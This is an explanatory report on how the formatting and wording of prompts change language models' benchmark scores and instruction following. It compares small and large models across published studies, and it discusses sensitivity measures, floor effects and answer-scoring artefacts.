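# Prompt sensitivity and multi-constraint instruction following in small and large language models

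## What are prompt sensitivity and multi-constraint instruction following?

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's answers change when the form of the prompt (the text the model receives as input) changes but the task does not. Multi-constraint instruction following is a model's ability to satisfy every explicit requirement in a request with several. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one.

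### One question in several forms

Suppose a shop uses a language model to sort customer reviews. The table shows the shop's prompt and three prompt variants, which change the form of the prompt but not the task. Every version contains two few-shot examples, which are solved examples that come before the question and show the model what an answer looks like.

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Original | Is each review positive or negative? Review: Lovely sound. Answer: positive. Review: It broke in a week. Answer: negative. Review: The strap feels cheap. Answer: |
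| Reformatted | Is each review positive or negative? REVIEW - Lovely sound. ANSWER - positive. REVIEW - It broke in a week. ANSWER - negative. REVIEW - The strap feels cheap. ANSWER - |
| Reworded | Label each review as positive or negative. Review: Lovely sound. Answer: positive. Review: It broke in a week. Answer: negative. Review: The strap feels cheap. Answer: |
| Examples reordered | Is each review positive or negative? Review: It broke in a week. Answer: negative. Review: Lovely sound. Answer: positive. Review: The strap feels cheap. Answer: |

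A person would call the last review negative all four times, but models are less dependable. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) had an open model sort short passages into four kinds of stereotype. Removing the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. They chose that task as an illustration, and accuracy changed far less on most of their tasks.

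Wording can also change a model's answers. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested small edits on Llama 2 models and ChatGPT, including adding a greeting or a closing "Thank you". Of these edits, rephrasing a question as a command, for instance changing "Which label is best?" to "Select the best label", typically changed the most answers.

### One request with four constraints

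A constraint is one explicit requirement on a response. For example, a request to describe a kettle might have four constraints: use at most 30 words, include the word "steel", use no commas, and end with the exact phrase "Order today." Suppose a model writes, "This steel kettle boils a litre in two minutes, keeps it hot for an hour and pours without a drip. Order today." The response has 22 words, includes "steel" and ends correctly, but it breaks the third constraint because it contains a comma.

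The model met three of the four constraints, so its per-constraint pass rate (the share of individual constraints satisfied) is 75%. Its joint pass rate (the share of prompts on which it satisfies every constraint) is zero, because it failed one constraint on the only prompt. If the shop's software splits text at commas, that one failure could make the output unusable.

All four requirements are verifiable constraints, meaning that a short program can check them, unlike "write in a funny tone". *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built from 25 types of verifiable constraint, including these four.

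### Stability and compliance

Here, stability means giving the same answer to the same task however it is worded, and compliance means satisfying everything in the request. A model can have either without the other. If it adds the comma under every wording of the kettle request, it is stable but never compliant. If the review question also requires a one-word answer in lower case with no punctuation, a model that replies "negative" to one wording and "positive" to another is compliant both times but not stable.

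Stability is also different from accuracy. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, measured how much a model's labels vary over 30 rephrasings of a task description. Their score is the entropy of the labels divided by its maximum, −Σ p ln p / ln C, where p is the average probability of each label across the rephrasings and C is the number of labels. A score of 0 means the same label every time and 1 means an even scatter, and computing it doesn't require the correct answers. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was more stable on the Web of Science dataset, where it scored 0.043, than on TREC, a dataset of questions to sort by type, where it scored 0.127. But it was less accurate on Web of Science, with an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.627 against 0.848 on TREC.

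Rewording a request that contains constraints tests prompt sensitivity and instruction following together. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten closely related versions of each IFEval prompt. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th on the original prompts but 7th when a model had to pass all ten versions, which suggests that a score from one wording is not enough to judge how reliably a model follows instructions.

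### Models and their sizes

A model's parameter count is the number of weights that training adjusts. At two bytes per weight, a model of 8 billion parameters occupies 16 gigabytes and one of 70 billion occupies 140, so the count largely determines which machines can run it. Most models use every weight to compute every token, but mixture-of-experts models hold several alternative blocks of weights and use a routing step to pick a few blocks for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, which Errica and colleagues also tested, has about 47 billion parameters in total and about 13 billion active per token, according to its developer, Mistral AI. Comparing such models by size requires both counts, because memory use depends on the total and computation depends on the active count.

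In this report, a small model has a publicly known size of up to about 8 billion parameters, and a large model has downloadable weights and about 70 billion parameters or more. The report gives the sizes of models in between. These cut-offs are conventions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) uses nearly the same limit for small models in its audit of 15 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

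Closed frontier models cannot be classed as small or large by parameter count, because their developers do not publish it. Salinas and Morstatter, for example, tested ChatGPT alongside Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Only the three Llama 2 models can be ordered by size, although it is natural to assume that ChatGPT is the largest.

Models of the same size can behave differently because they were trained differently. A base model has learned only to predict text. Lists of questions are common in its training text, so it may continue a question given on its own with another question. Instruction tuning further trains a base model to carry out requests, using example responses, human preferences or automatic rewards. Some developers release both versions at the same size, such as Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, so researchers can study the effect of tuning while holding size fixed.

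The way a model chooses its next token also affects every measurement. At each step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, whereas sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. Under sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers on two runs, so a researcher comparing two prompts cannot easily separate the effect of wording from chance. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, uses greedy decoding for this reason. Greedy decoding does not guarantee identical outputs, however. Errica and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and fixed the random seed, but still describe the behaviour only as "quasi-deterministic".

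### Four measures of sensitivity

Four simple measures recur in the experiments. Each starts from one set of questions and several prompt variants.

Spread is the best accuracy minus the worst across the prompt variants. It is easy to interpret, but it depends only on the best and worst prompts, and it never shrinks as researchers add more. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Spreads over 5 prompts and over 300 are therefore not directly comparable, even though papers use the same name for both.

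Standard deviation across prompts measures how far a prompt's accuracy typically is from the mean, calculated over all the prompts. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) reports it instead of spread, arguing that spread is too sensitive to outliers.

The flip share is the share of questions on which the answer changes between variants. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) counts flips by comparing the answer under a base prompt with the answer under each paraphrase. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), a study of 50 open models, uses the complement, the share of questions with identical answers under every template. Many answers can flip while accuracy barely changes. When Salinas and Morstatter added a single space to the start or end of prompts for ChatGPT, more than 500 of its 11,000 answers changed, but accuracy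 only went from 78.6% to 78.5% or 78.4% because new errors and new correct answers nearly cancelled out.

Worst-prompt accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy across a set of prompt variants. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* for using it as a lower bound on what a user will get, since users rarely know which phrasing suits a model.

These measures can differ on which of two models is steadier, even when the models have equal average accuracy. In a constructed example, two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions under each of six prompts. Model A answers 66 correctly under five of the prompts and 90 under the sixth. Model B answers 80 correctly under three prompts and 60 under the other three. Model A gets 50 questions right and 4 wrong under every prompt, and its answers to the other 46 vary. Model B gets 60 right and 20 wrong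 under every prompt, and it gets the other 20 right only under its three better prompts.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 70% | 70% | Equal |
| Spread | 24 points | 20 points | B |
| Standard deviation | 8.9 points | 10.0 points | A |
| Flip share | 46% | 20% | B |
| Worst-prompt accuracy | 66% | 60% | A |

Model A's spread comes entirely from one unusually good prompt. An equally bad prompt would have widened the spread just as much. The good prompt has less effect on standard deviation, which also takes the other five prompts into account, and no effect on worst-prompt accuracy. The flip share reflects changes in which 66 questions Model A answers correctly from prompt to prompt, which the accuracy figures don't show.

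"Worst prompt" can mean two things. The table uses the single worst prompt for the whole question set. Cao and colleagues take the worst prompt for each query and then average, so a question counts only if the model answers it correctly under every prompt. By that measure, Model A scores 50% and Model B 60%, which reverses their ranking.

Sadrieh calls the whole-dataset view global and the per-question view local, and shows that the global gap between the best and worst prompt can never exceed the local one. In the example, Model A has a global gap of 24 points and a local gap of 46, while both gaps are 20 points for Model B. Across 11 test datasets and four models that he fine-tuned, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the global gap was on average 54% smaller than the local gap. This suggests that much prompt sensitivity comes from particular pairings of a phrasing and a question, which a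 table of accuracy per prompt will not show.

### The floor effect

A third model that answers "yes" to everything would score 50% under every prompt if half the correct answers were "yes". Its spread and standard deviation would be zero and its answers would never flip, so it would beat both A and B on three of the four measures. Only its worst-prompt accuracy would show that it is useless.

This is the extreme case of the floor effect, in which a model near chance accuracy can look stable because its accuracy has little room to fall. A misleading format can still push a model below chance, as the 4.3% on Sclar and colleagues' four-way task shows. Models that get nearly everything right face a corresponding ceiling. Models with middling accuracy have the most room to vary. If a model answers a question correctly under a share p of the prompts, the variance of its score is p(1 − p), which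 is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9.

The effect matters when comparing models of different sizes because small models usually score lower. Cao and colleagues gave seven models eleven versions of each query, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses against its own. Gemma 2B had the lowest average win rate, 15.3%, and also the smallest standard deviation, 11.8 points. Gemma 7B averaged 31.0% with a standard deviation of 19.1 points. The 2B model's smaller standard deviation seems mostly to reflect its lower win rates, which limit how much its scores can vary. Its win rate ran from 36.6% on the best phrasing of each query down to 4.4% on the worst, while the 7B model's ran from 62.4% to 8.7%. The smaller model kept 12% of its best performance and the larger one 14%, so I would not call either robust.

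Sadrieh measures per-question variance only on solvable questions, those that the model gets right under at least one prompt, so that consistent failure doesn't count as stability. A model that always answers "yes" would still look stable, because it is right every time on the questions whose answer is "yes". Detecting this requires reporting accuracy alongside stability, and *Flip-Flop Consistency* reports both for the same reason.

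### The claims about size

People usually believe that small models are more sensitive than large ones to changes in a prompt's form, that they drop more constraints, and that more parameters or more instruction tuning will fix both problems. Karmakar and Chatterjee say practitioners often assume that robustness improves with parameter count.

People run small models on phones and private machines when cost, latency or privacy rules out a larger one, and unstable answers and missed constraints then reach the user directly. The claims also matter for judging what a model of a given size can do, because a weakness caused by training or scoring would be little evidence of the limits of an 8-billion-parameter model.

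Early evidence on the first claim is mixed. Salinas and Morstatter saw fewer changed answers as Llama 2 grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, which did not surprise them because they expected smaller models to rely more on spurious correlations. Sclar and colleagues tested the same three sizes of Llama 2 and found large spreads at every size, even after instruction tuning. Both results may be correct, because the first study counted changed answers, the second measured spread, and they used different tasks and prompt changes.

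## Do small models swing more when only the formatting changes?

The experiments do not consistently show larger swings in small models. Some larger models are steadier than smaller models in the same family, and others are less steady. Models of about the same size often differ from each other more than small models differ from large ones. The scoring method also affects the results, because a program that misreads one format makes the model look sensitive to formatting.

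### How FormatSpread estimates the spread

Sclar and colleagues believed theirs was the first study devoted to prompt formatting. Their tool, FormatSpread, uses a grammar to generate equivalent formats for a task, then a search to estimate the best and worst accuracy among them without scoring every format in full.

The grammar breaks a prompt into fields. In the format "Passage: ... || Answer: ...", each field has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for the text. The double bar joins the fields. FormatSpread can swap the separator for a dash, a double colon or a line break, change the joining string, and put the descriptor in capitals, lower case or title case. If a task lists options, it can renumber them from A and B to 1 and 2 or I and II, and change the brackets around them. It never changes the descriptor's wording, so "Passage" can become "PASSAGE"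 but not "Text". This is why Sclar and colleagues can assume that all the formats mean the same thing.

A few rules keep the formats natural. For example, if the fields share a line, no label can have a line break after it. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction that mentions them changes too.

Scoring 320 formats on a task with 2,500 questions would take 800,000 evaluations. FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling to estimate the spread with far fewer. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy, starting from the accuracy of the original format. In each round it draws one value at random from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution, so promising formats get most of the questions. It uses half of its evaluations to find the best format this way and the other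 half to find the worst, testing the format with the lowest draw instead. With 5% of the 800,000 evaluations, it came within 2 points of the true spread.

Sclar and colleagues applied it to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with 10 random formats per task. They kept the few-shot examples and their order fixed, so that only the formatting varied. The median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples, and a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting. The largest reported difference was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. On one task, writing "comment" and "answer" in lower case instead of capitals raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

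Spreads stayed large at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so size does not eliminate format sensitivity, though it may still reduce it. A longer search over 320 formats gave Llama 2 70B a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. The higher median does not show that the largest model is more sensitive to format, because the 7.5-point figure came from only 10 formats and spread grows with the number tried.

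In the same search, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2. It was scored more strictly, but stricter scoring widened the other models' spreads, so scoring probably doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 was steadier. GPT-3.5's size is unpublished, so the comparison can't show an effect of parameter count.

Good formats also transfer poorly between sizes. When one format beat another on Llama 2 7B, it also did so on the 13B model only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Which of two sizes scores higher can therefore depend on the format used. When Llama 2 13B and 70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the lead reversed by at least 2 points under another.

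### Fewer changed answers in larger Llama models

Salinas and Morstatter come closest to supporting the usual belief. They found that larger Llama 2 models changed fewer answers, but their accuracy results are more mixed. The table shows the spread in accuracy, in percentage points, within two groups of their prompts, calculated from their reported accuracies over all 11 tasks.

| Prompt change | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
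|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting, thanks, or question rephrased as a command | 9.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Requested output format (Python list, JSON, XML, CSV, YAML or none) | 4.3 | 4.0 | 12.6 |

Adding a greeting to the prompt changed the larger models' scores less than the smaller models', but the 70B model had by far the widest spread when the requested output format changed, scoring 68.8% with JSON and 56.2% with XML. Asking for XML instead of JSON changes what the model has to produce as well as how the prompt looks, so the second row does not measure only formatting in FormatSpread's sense.

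The 7B model scored only 41.8% on the baseline prompt, which makes both rows harder to interpret. Random guessing would average about 42%, because eight of the tasks have two possible answers, one has three, one has four and one asks for a number. A model that scores near chance may change its answer after a trivial edit, which would raise the count of changed predictions. The trend with size could therefore be due to differences in accuracy.

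### Ten models from 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters

Karmakar and Chatterjee compared size and spread directly in ten instruction-tuned models, using five benchmarks:

- SST-2: whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- MNLI: whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither.
- AG News: which of four topics a news item belongs to.
- ARC-Challenge: school science questions, mostly with four options.
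- MMLU-Pro: harder exam questions with up to ten options.

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested each model on the same 500 questions per benchmark under five prompt variants, with greedy decoding. One variant paraphrased the task, one moved the instruction, one added three solved examples and one dropped the explicit instruction. The fifth changed the output format, and on the two reasoning benchmarks it asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the fifth out of their spreads because of a scoring fault described below. Each spread therefore combines several kinds of prompt change, and none isolates the effect of separators or casing.

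The table gives the spreads in points. The last two rows give Spearman's rank correlation between model size and spread, and its p-value. A correlation of −1 would mean that larger models always had smaller spreads, and +1 that they always had larger ones.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 | 20.2 | 11.0 | 41.4 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
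| Gemma-3-1B | 1.0 | 29.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 | 17.6 | 14.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 | 39.8 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.1 | 2.8 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 27.0 | 11.0 | 53.6 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.0 | 45.6 | 25.4 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B | 7.0 | 91.6 | 53.8 | 75.4 | 56.8 | 26.0 |
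| Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 50.0 | 25.4 | 37.4 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.6 | 9.6 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 4.8 | 18.8 |
| Correlation with size | | +0.261 | +0.474 | −0.244 | +0.015 | +0.304 |
| p-value | | 0.466 | 0.166 | 0.497 | 0.967 | 0.393 |

None of the correlations is significant, and four of the five are positive, which is the opposite of what people expect. Karmakar and Chatterjee's clearest contrast is on SST-2, where Phi-4-mini had a spread of 8.4 points (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 12.0) and Mistral-7B, with nearly twice the parameters, had 50.0 (44.8 to 54.6). But it is hard to call any of these models robust in general, because their rankings change between datasets. On MMLU-Pro, Mistral-7B had the smallest spread of all ten models, 1.4 points against 10.6 for Phi-4-mini. Qwen-2.5-3B was the steadiest model on SST-2 but the second least steady on both MNLI and AG News.

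Three families appear at two sizes each, which gives 15 comparisons between models with more similar training across the five benchmarks. The larger model had the smaller spread in three, all Qwen, and the same spread in two. It had the larger spread in the other ten, although several of those gaps are small for samples of 500 questions. The floor effect may be part of the explanation.

Ten models are too few to settle whether small models swing more. A rank correlation across ten models has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were −0.5, a fairly strong tendency for larger models to be steadier, a sample that size would show a significant result only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 30 models. For ARC-Challenge, where the measured correlation was almost zero, an approximate 95% interval runs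 from −0.6 to 0.6.

Most families contribute only one model, so the effect of size is also hard to separate from that of training method. Karmakar and Chatterjee acknowledge this and limit their claim to models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, where they advise against using parameter count as a stand-in for robustness. That seems right, but every model in the sample is small, so the audit cannot show whether an 8B model is less steady than a 70B one.

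### When the scoring program causes the swing

DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B had the widest spread on all five benchmarks. DeepSeek made it by distillation, training a Qwen model on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its spread on SST-2 was 91.6 points, so its accuracy under the worst prompt was at most 8.4%, on a task where guessing would score about 50%. The score was probably that low because the scoring program could find no answer in most responses, not because the model misjudged the film reviews. Models like this one tend to write out their reasoning before they answer, and the audit cut responses off after 32 tokens under these prompts. Karmakar and Chatterjee did not test this explanation.

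Without this model, which may be mis-scored, all five correlations between size and spread are lower, ranging from −0.44 to 0.38. The signs are still mixed and none is significant, but the correlation for ARC-Challenge changes from slightly positive (0.015) to negative (−0.17).

Karmakar and Chatterjee did trace a similar problem in the prompt variant that they excluded. On ARC-Challenge it worked like this:

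1. The prompt told the model to think step by step and give the letter of the correct answer on the last line.
2. The model typically began with a word such as "The", "Looking" or "Let".
3. The scoring program checked whether the first character was one of the answer letters. Since T and L are not, it searched the lines, starting from the end, for a letter standing alone.
4. It usually found none, because the model had put its answer inside a sentence. The program then fell back on the first character and marked the response wrong.

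The rule could also give credit by luck. A response that began with "Because" would count as an answer of B.

Under this scorer, accuracy for the five main models fell to between 9.8% and 19.8%, 72 to 88% below their averages on the other four prompts. All five scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Karmakar and Chatterjee then tried two other ways of scoring the same responses. One searched the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is B". The other appended "Final answer:" to each response and had the model generate one more letter, limited to A, B, C or D. The table shows accuracy in percent.

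| Model | Mean of the other four prompts | Reasoning prompt, first-character scorer | Reasoning prompt, phrase search | Reasoning prompt, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

On average, the phrase search recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy and the forced letter recovered 102.7%. The second figure is above 100% because two of the models did better after reasoning than they had on the other prompts. The phrase search worked worst on Qwen-2.5-7B, which sometimes repeated "B. B. B." until it hit the length limit, so the search picked up the wrong letter.

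If the audit had counted this variant, Qwen-2.5-7B's spread on ARC-Challenge would have risen from 4.8 points to at least 79. One of the steadiest models on that benchmark would have looked extremely brittle, even though its answers were about as good as before. Claims that small models are brittle are therefore hard to assess without knowing how the researchers extracted the answers.

Sclar and colleagues saw the same thing on a larger scale. Their main results use probability ranking, which takes the valid option the model rates most probable, so the answer is always a valid option. When they instead required the output to begin with the correct answer, the median spread rose from 7.5 points to between 12 and 28, depending on the model. They found that models often failed by producing no valid option, which especially held back the smaller ones. Strict scoring may therefore exaggerate how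 much size affects a model's ability to do the task.

Whether such failures count as artefacts depends on how the model is used. If software reads only the first character of a reply, a correct answer at the end of a paragraph is useless to it. But this is a failure to follow the output format, which a better prompt or parser may fix without a larger model. The audit also doesn't show that this fault affects small models more, and a 70B model that reasons before answering would fail the same first-character test.

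### Comparisons with larger models

Two other studies compare models of the same family across a wider range of sizes. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating few-shot examples. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, comma and question mark, on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Their benchmarks were MMLU (four-option exam questions), ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA (five-option questions about everyday knowledge).

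Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, studied multiple-choice questions about images. They combined four ways of labelling the options, four delimiters after the label and three separators between options, which gives 48 formats. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options to cancel out any preference for a position. They compared model sizes on V*Bench, a set of questions about small details in high-resolution images.

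The table gives each model's worst and best accuracy in percent, with the spread in points in brackets. The two GPT-5.2 models are closed, and OpenAI does not publish their sizes.

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 30 characters | Llama-3.1-8B: 33.7 to 52.0 (18.3) | Llama-3.1-70B: 64.2 to 80.2 (16.1) |
| ARC-Challenge, 30 characters | Llama-3.1-8B: 41.9 to 47.7 (5.8) | Llama-3.1-70B: 67.2 to 69.8 (2.6) |
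| CommonsenseQA, 30 characters | Llama-3.1-8B: 22.3 to 51.4 (29.1) | Llama-3.1-70B: 35.0 to 74.9 (40.0) |
| V*Bench, 48 formats | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 72.7 to 81.7 (9.1) | Qwen2.5-VL-32B: 78.9 to 81.5 (2.7) |
| V*Bench, 48 formats | Gemma-3-4B: 32.3 to 36.3 (3.9) | Gemma-3-27B: 41.8 to 47.7 (5.9) |
| V*Bench, 48 formats | GPT-5.2-nano: 57.2 to 61.4 (4.2) | GPT-5.2-mini: 67.6 to 71.8 (4.2) |

Su and colleagues conclude that robustness does not improve with scale, citing CommonsenseQA, but in their figures the 70B model has a smaller spread on the other two benchmarks. On MMLU, however, the 70B model's standard deviation across characters was slightly higher (4.1 points against 3.7), so the result there depends on the measure. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently steadier, since Qwen2.5-VL improved with size and Gemma-3 did not. In the text they state a spread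 of 7.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the minimum and maximum they report differ by 9.1.

In both rows where the larger model has the wider spread, the smaller model's worst score is close to chance, so it could not have fallen much further. Guessing would score 20% on CommonsenseQA, where Llama-3.1-8B fell to 22.3% with its worst character. After rotation, each V*Bench question appears once per answer option, so guessing would get one version of each question right on average. That is 192 of 596, or about 32%, almost exactly Gemma-3-4B's worst result. In the other four rows, the larger model was steadier in three and equal in one.

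The Qwen pair is the strongest evidence here that larger models can vary less across formats. The two models have similar average accuracy, 77.4% and 80.5%, so accuracy can't easily explain why the smaller model's spread is more than three times as wide. But this is one pair tested on 192 questions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat the 32B model under 7 of the 48 formats.

Formatting affects closed models too. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU ranged from 78.6% when "@" separated the examples to 33.0% with "?", a spread of 45.6 points that Su and colleagues describe as nearly three times that of the open models. However, they scored the open models from the probabilities of the answer options, which OpenAI's interface did not supply, so for GPT-4o they used a custom filter to extract answers from the generated text. The filter might have missed some valid answers, and the first-character fault shows how much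 that can change measured accuracy.

Spread can differ more between model families than between model sizes. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B had a spread of 5.1 points, compared with 29.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 40.0 for Llama-3.1-70B. The test setup can matter even more. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.1% on ARC-Challenge in Su and colleagues' experiments and 89.7% in Karmakar and Chatterjee's, which used different prompts and scoring. This 42-point gap is nearly twice the difference Su and colleagues found between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on the same benchmark.

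Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that models of similar size may react so differently to a format because their tokenizers split the text into tokens differently. Some tokenizers turn "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the model never receives "A" as its own token, although it has to answer "A". In formats where this happened, accuracy fell by an average of 43.4 points for LLaVA-1.5, 30.6 for LLaVA-OneVision and 18.3 for Qwen2-VL, all 7B models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was unaffected. Gemma-3's tokenizer kept the letter separate in all 48 formats, and Gemma-3-4B varied least of the seven models in the main study.

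## Do small models swing more when the wording changes?

Replacing words with synonyms lowers accuracy by about the same number of points across open models of 12 billion parameters or more. Models below that size often lose fewer points, mainly because they start with lower accuracy, but most lose a larger share of their original accuracy. The evidence that small models are less steady is therefore somewhat stronger for wording than for formatting, but the effect of size is hard to separate from that of accuracy.

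### Synonyms and syntax across 23 models

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison by size in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They tested 17 open models with 0.27 to 235 billion parameters and six closed models on an original and two rewritten versions of each question, with no examples in the prompt.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the synonym version by replacing words throughout the question and its answer options, with instructions to preserve the meaning and any technical terms. For the syntax version, a parser identified the parts of each sentence and a program chose a suitable transformation, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. Llama then made that change and kept the words the same.

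The three benchmarks were MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. SQuAD has questions about Wikipedia passages, and the model has to copy each answer from the passage. AMEGA has open questions about clinical cases, and a language model grades the answers against medical guidelines. The table shows the average drop across all 23 models, and the correlation between model size (on a logarithmic scale) and the drop from synonyms. A positive correlation means that larger models tended to lose more.

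| Benchmark and score | Drop from synonyms | Drop from syntax | Correlation of size with synonym drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in % | 7.72 | 1.64 | +0.84 |
| SQuAD, F1 out of 100 | 3.38 | 2.72 | −0.47 |
| AMEGA, points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 | −0.67 |

Syntax changes gave the same split, with a correlation of +0.72 on MMLU and −0.79 on SQuAD. Kostić and colleagues conclude that the effect of size depends on the task, and that greater size can make a model more fragile. In the table, only the MMLU figure supports the second claim, and it is weaker evidence than it appears.

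### How much each model had to lose

Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original MMLU questions, where guessing would score 25%. Replacing words with synonyms lowered its score by only 0.9 points because it was already close to chance. Gemma-3-270M started below chance, at 13.3%, and gained 0.3 points. These two models are at the small end of the size range and have drops near zero, so they raise the correlation.

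A fairer comparison divides each drop by the model's accuracy above chance. Llama-3.3-70B scored 80.4%, which is 55.4 points above chance, and lost 9.3 points, or 17% of that margin. The last column of the table gives this share for every open model except Gemma-3-270M. Kostić and colleagues did not report these shares, which are calculated from the published scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the table gives the active parameters in brackets.

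| Model | Parameters (billions) | Original accuracy (%) | Drop from synonyms (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 25.7 | 0.9 | Not meaningful |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1 | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 71.2 | 8.7 | 19% |
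| Gemma-3-27B | 27 | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 (3) | 77.2 | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 (22) | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |
| Ministral-8B | 8 | 61.7 | 7.6 | 21% |
| Mistral-Small | 24 | 76.6 | 9.3 | 18% |
| Mistral-Large | 123 | 80.0 | 9.4 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 21 (4) | 81.4 | 9.6 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 117 (5) | 86.1 | 9.7 | 16% |

The largest model in each family lost a smaller share than the smallest, except in Gemma-3, where the share is nearly flat across sizes. Across the 15 models with a meaningful share, size correlates at +0.73 with the raw drop and −0.74 with the share lost, so larger models look more sensitive to wording by the first measure and less sensitive by the second.

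The comparison depends on whether the change is measured relative to correct answers or to errors. Relative to errors, the larger models look worse again. Llama-3.3-70B's error rate rose by nearly half, from 19.6% to 28.9%, while Llama-3.2-3B's rose by only a sixth, from 42.0% to 49.0%. This relative increase may matter most to someone who chooses a large model because it makes few mistakes. But the 70B model's error rate after rewriting was still far below the 3B model's error rate before rewriting.

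If the rewriting simply damaged some questions, the natural measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that a model loses. Suppose 16% of the questions became unanswerable, so that every model had to guess on those. Llama-3.3-70B, with 80.4% accuracy, would then lose 8.9 points, and Llama-3.1-8B, with 62.8%, would lose 6.0. They actually lost 9.3 and 8.1, so damaged questions would explain nearly all of the larger model's drop but leave about two points of the smaller model's unexplained.

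The rewording probably damaged some questions. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, the correct answer to a question about Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A person who knows the theory could still work out the answer, but the question now also tests whether the model recognises an unfamiliar name for it. On SQuAD, the rewriter had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, and scores fell by less than half as much.

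More accurate models have more points to lose on MMLU, up to a plateau, so the result does not show that larger models are less robust to rewording. The nine open models with 12 billion parameters or more all lost between 8.4 and 9.7 points. Smaller models are more fragile only if the right measure is the share of accuracy lost, and even then the difference is modest.

### Small models on clinical questions

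AMEGA tests whether rewording matters when a model has to write out medical advice. It has 20 cases written by physicians, with 135 open questions and 1,337 weighted grading criteria. Because the questions are open, a model cannot score by guessing a letter.

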